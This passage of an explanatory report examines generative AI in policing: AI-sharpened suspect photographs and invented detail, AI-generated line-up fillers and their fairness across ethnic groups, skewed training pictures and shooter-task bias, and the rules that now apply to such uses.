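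Experiments support this harm for some older composites, but it remains a conjecture for generated ones because it is not yet known whether realism makes memory contamination worse. An experiment could test this by showing people a staged crime and having an artist sketch the culprit from their descriptions. One group would then see only the sketch, another would see a generated portrait based on it, and a third would see neither. A line-up a week later would show which group most often chose an innocent person who resembled the portrait.

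A second risk arises if police run a generated portrait through facial-recognition software. The software will search for people who resemble the details the image generator invented as well as those the witness remembered. Wessler said police departments have run sketches through such software, which isn't designed for them. None of the reports about Goodyear says that its police ran generated portraits through facial-recognition software.

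### Why sharpening a face invents detail

A security camera may record a face only 32 pixels wide. Enlarging it to 256 pixels wide replaces each original pixel with 64, eight across and eight down, but the camera never recorded most of the detail needed to fill them. Ordinary enlargement blends the existing colours smoothly and leaves the face blurred, while a generative tool draws a sharp face that is consistent with the blur.

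Many different faces are consistent with the same blur. If x is a possible sharp face and y is the blurred picture, the probability of each face is:

P(x | y) ∝ P(y | x) × P(x)

P(y | x) measures how well face x, once blurred by a camera, would match picture y. A demographic default enters through P(x), which is how common such a face is in what the model has learned. For example, a picture taken under a streetlight might fit a light-skinned man in shadow and a darker-skinned man in bright light equally well. If the model treats the light-skinned face as nine times as common, a tool that samples faces in proportion to their probability will draw it nine times in ten, and a tool that always returns the most probable face will draw it every time.

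Sharpening a pixelated photograph can change a person's apparent race. In a 2020 example from outside policing, a user gave a pixelated photograph of Barack Obama to PULSE, a research tool that turns pixelated faces into sharp ones, and it produced an image of a white man. The example doesn't show how often current tools do this, or whether they do it more when the request mentions a crime.

The clearest observed harm from an enhanced suspect photograph came after a gunman killed the American activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. The German broadcaster DW reports that social media users compared an AI-sharpened picture of the suspect with the mugshot of the man in custody. They noticed differences in the ears, mouth and facial structure, which the sharpening had created, and concluded that the FBI had caught the wrong man. Invented details like these could also make an innocent person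 look guilty.

At least one police agency has decided to stop enhancing suspect photographs with AI. Weston (2026), in *Martin County Sheriff's Office will no longer use artificial intelligence*, reports that the North Carolina agency posted an AI-altered image to help identify people connected with a break-in at a speedway, then later took it down. Sheriff Drew Robinson announced the decision in September 2026.

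Courts have said little about such pictures. In *State v. Puloka* (2024), a trial judge in King County, Washington, refused to admit a phone video that the defence in a murder case had enhanced with AI. The judge found that forensic video analysts had not generally accepted the method and that the result could confuse the jury. The ruling doesn't bind other courts, and it concerned video of a shooting, not a generated portrait. But the same objection would apply to a sharpened face, because nobody can tell from the picture which details the camera recorded.

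### What a fair line-up requires

In a photo line-up, a witness sees the suspect's photograph among pictures of *fillers*, people police know to be innocent. A witness who is guessing will often pick a filler, which does little harm. Picking an innocent suspect is dangerous because it adds evidence against someone police already suspect.

Fillers protect an innocent suspect only if they are plausible choices. If the witness described a Black man and only one of six photographs shows a Black man, the witness can choose him without remembering his face. But fillers can be too similar to the suspect. In an experiment with 4,915 people in *Suspect-filler similarity* (2026), copying a suspect's distinctive feature too closely onto the fillers made witnesses less likely to identify the culprit and did not protect innocent suspects. In a second experiment, close copying was better when an innocent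 suspect's feature was identical to the culprit's.

AI-generated line-up fillers have practical advantages. Police can make them from the witness's description instead of searching a limited collection of photographs, which may contain few people from a minority group. Some German states also restrict the use of real people's faces as fillers, so police there already alter or merge photographs.

### Tests of generated fillers

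The strongest positive evidence comes from Bell, Menne and colleagues (2024), in *On the advantages of using AI-generated images of filler faces*. They showed 766 people a video of a staged assault with four culprits, then four line-ups of six faces. Two included a culprit and two included an innocent suspect. The fillers were either images generated in Adobe Photoshop or photographs from a database. Some participants saw all six faces together and others saw them one at a time.

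The table gives rates calculated from the published counts. In a fair line-up of six, a witness who guesses should pick an innocent suspect about 17% of the time.

| Line-up | Culprit chosen when present | Innocent suspect chosen when culprit absent | Innocent suspect's share of all choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Together, generated fillers | 30% | 5% | 11% |
| Together, database fillers | 35% | 10% | 22% |
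| One at a time, generated fillers | 35% | 10% | 14% |
| One at a time, database fillers | 34% | 14% | 21% |

Witnesses chose the innocent suspect less often with generated fillers, and their ability to detect the culprit didn't differ significantly. Bell and colleagues also estimated how often people picked the suspect only because the suspect's photograph stood out. With generated fillers, the estimate was indistinguishable from zero, and the researchers called those line-ups perfectly fair.

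That conclusion may be slightly too strong, because their measure can't fall below zero. It can detect a suspect who stands out but not fillers who draw choices away from the suspect. With generated fillers, the innocent suspects received 13% of all choices across the two kinds of line-up, a little less than the expected 17%. The difference is small and could be due to chance. If generated fillers do draw choices away from suspects, they would protect innocent suspects but also help guilty ones.

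The study also provides little evidence about demographic defaults, because all the suspects and fillers were young white men, as the prompts specified. Every face was only 142 pixels wide on a black background, which could hide the odd skin or hair texture that makes some generated pictures recognizable. A study by Greenspan and Bergold (2025) also found no drawback to synthetic fillers, but it too used white male targets.

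### Why race may matter more for fillers

Dörsch, Nichols and colleagues (2026), in *Towards synthetic fillers for fair photo lineups*, tested whether generated fillers keep the suspect's apparent ethnicity. They converted a mugshot into 18 layers of numbers that an image model can turn back into a face. They then added random noise to the four middle layers:

new layer = old layer + ε × k × n

Here n is the noise, k is a weight for that layer and ε sets the overall strength. A larger ε makes the filler look less like the suspect. The method assumes that these layers mostly encode a person's identity, so that changing them does not affect age, gender or ethnicity.

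The researchers made seven fillers for each of 300 mugshots and used commercial software to estimate the fillers' ethnicity. The last column of the table shows the new method's rates as the average number of mismatched faces in a line-up.

| Suspect | Fillers with the same ethnicity, earlier method | Same, new method | Mismatched fillers out of seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 99.9% | 98.1% | 0.1 |
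| Black | 17.6% | 78.9% | 1.5 |
| Asian | 29.1% | 53.0% | 3.3 |

The assumption therefore works well for white suspects and much less well for Asian ones. If police used these fillers without checking them, an Asian suspect would on average appear with about three people whom the software didn't classify as Asian. Dörsch and colleagues suggest unbalanced training data as one possible cause. Mistakes by the classification software could be another.

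The figure for Black suspects needs checking. The study reports an overall rate of 89.4%, but three equal groups with the rates above would average 76.7%. Its ethnicity rates for Black women and Black men (76.3% and 81.4%) are also identical to its gender rates for them, so one pair may be a copying error.

The researchers then showed 452 people six line-ups, with one suspect for each combination of three ethnic groups and two genders. Participants looked at pictures of the suspect for ten seconds, did a short distracting task and chose from eight faces. People without expertise in biometrics were right 70% of the time, compared with 12.5% for random guessing. The rates were 68% for Asian suspects, 75% for Black suspects and 67% for white suspects.

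These similar averages don't show that unchecked fillers are fair to every group. The researchers picked the final seven for each suspect by hand from batches of about 50 candidates, so they could remove faces of the wrong apparent ethnicity. The suspect was also present in every line-up, so the test couldn't measure how often a witness would choose an innocent suspect. With only one suspect per combination, an unusual face could decide the result. People identified the Asian woman 82% of the time, but the Asian man 53%.

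A simpler check would be to show the witness's description to people who had never seen the culprit and ask them to guess which of the eight faces was the suspect's. If many more than one in eight guessed correctly, a witness could pick out the suspect without remembering the culprit.

### Does the real suspect stand out?

If the other faces in a line-up are AI-generated, they could expose a real suspect by looking too typical. *AI Hyperrealism*, by Miller, Steward and colleagues, reports that people judged white AI faces to be human more often than real white faces. BPS's *AI faces seem realer than real* adds that the AI faces were more average and less distinctive. A witness might not notice that five faces are artificial, but the suspect's could still stand out because of an uneven nose or unusual ears.

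Line-ups with AI-generated fillers could be less fair to suspects who aren't white. Geradts (2026), in *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison*, generated faces for 18 ancestry groups and discarded those that were too similar to one another. With one image model, 70% of the West African candidates were near-duplicates, compared with 26% of the Northern European ones. If five fillers closely resembled one another, a suspect who didn't look like them would be easy to spot.

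Face-recognition software measured this similarity, but it may itself be worse at telling some groups apart, so Geradts compared the generated faces with real ones. The excess similarity relative to real faces was still about twice as large for the non-white groups as for the white groups. This difference almost disappeared with a second generator, FLUX.2, though its faces were more alike overall. Police would have to check the particular generator they use.

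Experiments support both the uneven preservation of ethnicity and the extra similarity of some groups' faces. The resulting harm to real suspects is conjecture, because nobody seems to have tested line-ups of unfiltered fillers with innocent Black and Asian suspects.

East Texas A&M's *Can AI Make Police Lineups Fairer?* describes a $100,000 study, announced in September 2026 and led by the experimental psychologist Curt Carlson. Carlson worries that one real booking photograph may stand out among five generated fillers, or that the fillers may resemble a guilty suspect too closely. Participants will wear eye-tracking glasses that record which faces they look at and for how long, and thousands more will take part online. If people who haven't seen the culprit look at the real photograph first, that would be a warning sign that it stands out, even if few of them choose it. The study has no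 results yet.

### Training pictures and decisions to shoot

There is much less evidence about generated pictures in police training. Smith, Shute and colleagues (2025), in *Landscape Study of Generative Artificial Intelligence in the Criminal Justice System*, list training scenarios and realistic virtual environments among the possible uses. They describe generative AI as early-stage and find little evidence for or against its promised benefits in criminal justice. There seems to be no published count of who appears as the attacker, victim or bystander in generated police training material.

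The closest research on the possible effects of such pictures uses the *shooter task*, in which participants see a man holding either a gun or a harmless object and must quickly press "shoot" or "don't shoot". In *The Police Officer's Dilemma* (2002), Correll and colleagues found that participants were quicker to shoot an armed man if he was Black, and quicker to decide against shooting an unarmed man if he was white.

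This bias can change with how often the task pairs Black men with weapons. When Correll and colleagues (2007) made Black men in the task armed more often, participants' racial bias increased. Plant and Peruche (2005) tested police officers in Florida, who at first mistakenly shot unarmed Black men in the simulation more often than unarmed white men. After many trials in which race was unrelated to having a weapon, that difference disappeared.

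An image generator could pair dark skin with weapons without anyone intending it. Suppose a trainer asks for 100 armed suspects and 100 unarmed bystanders. If 80 of the suspects and 30 of the bystanders have dark skin, then 73% of the dark-skinned people in the course are armed, compared with 22% of the light-skinned people. Trainees could learn to treat skin tone as a clue to whether someone is armed.

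Balancing only the suspects would only partly solve the problem. With 50 dark-skinned and 50 light-skinned suspects but the same bystanders, 63% of the dark-skinned people and 42% of the light-skinned people would be armed. The trainer has to give suspects and bystanders the same mix of skin tones so that skin tone doesn't predict who is armed.

Researchers disagree about how well results from the shooter task apply to real policing. A meta-analysis of 42 studies by Mekawi and Bresin (2015) found that people were quicker to shoot armed Black targets than armed white ones, but found no overall racial difference in mistaken shootings of unarmed targets. When James, James and Vila (2016) tested 80 officers in a realistic simulator with life-size video, the officers took longer to shoot armed Black suspects than armed white ones and were less likely to shoot unarmed Black suspects. The officers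 may have been unusually careful because they knew researchers were watching, but the shooter task, in which people press buttons at a computer, also leaves out much of a real encounter.

Experiments support the claim that pairings can change responses in a laboratory task, but it is conjecture that a skewed set of generated training pictures would change whom officers shoot.

### When controlled demographics are useful

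Generated faces are easier to defend when researchers choose the demographics deliberately and check them. *AI-generated human stimuli for experimental social science* tested pictures of police officers for use in experiments. There were three pictures for each of the 24 combinations of four races, two genders and three body types. A nationally representative sample of 513 Americans evaluated the 72 profiles a total of 2,565 times, or about 36 times per picture.

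Respondents recognised the intended race, gender and body type, and they noticed when the researchers changed one attribute in an otherwise identical picture. They had a better impression of muscular officers and rated heavy officers lower on several measures. It would be hard to separate the effect of body type from that of age, expression or uniform in photographs of real officers. Later users should still check for remaining differences between groups, such as friendlier expressions in one of them.

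Researchers use the same kind of control to test facial recognition. *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images* (2025) used synthetic faces balanced by race and gender, then gradually reduced the quality of the images. Geradts tested eight recognition systems on 4,991 generated people. In simulated security-camera images, the systems falsely matched South Asian, Southeast Asian and Afro-Caribbean faces two to three times as often as average, and European faces almost never.

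Such errors matter in court because forensic laboratories often report a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a similarity score is if two pictures show the same person than if they show different people. When the systems used one calibration for everybody, they overstated this evidence for some groups and understated it for others, with about a fivefold difference between the extremes. Tests on real faces showed bias in the same direction, but the measured bias halved when a second image generator was used. Generated faces can therefore show that a system treats groups differently, but a laboratory needs real pictures to measure the difference.

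### The rules police now follow

No US federal law seems to specifically cover generated portraits of suspects, so local decisions matter most. Goodyear's safeguards are its prosecutor's approval, the witness's approval, the disclaimer and the policy of treating portraits as leads only. None of these requires the department to record which features the witness described and which the generator added. If the department kept the pencil drawing, the prompts and every version of the picture, a defence lawyer could check where each feature came from.

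In November 2026, *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives* (Grigg, 2026) reported that the Maricopa County Attorney's Office, which had earlier approved Goodyear's method, had emailed police agencies about disclosing AI use in written reports. The warning does not cover portraits.

Line-ups have more detailed rules, though most predate image generators. A decree in the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia suggests seven fillers, while research-based recommendations call for at least five. Researchers also recommend that neither the witness nor the officer running the line-up know who the suspect is. These measures would help when the fillers are AI-generated, but none tests whether the suspect's photograph stands out as the only real one.

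The European Union goes further for some forensic tools. Geradts notes that its AI Act treats remote biometric identification, and AI that evaluates evidence in criminal investigations, as high-risk. Developers of these systems must check their training and test data for possible bias and make it as representative as possible. Those duties apply less clearly when an artist uses a general chatbot to finish a sketch, because the chatbot is making a picture rather than evaluating evidence.
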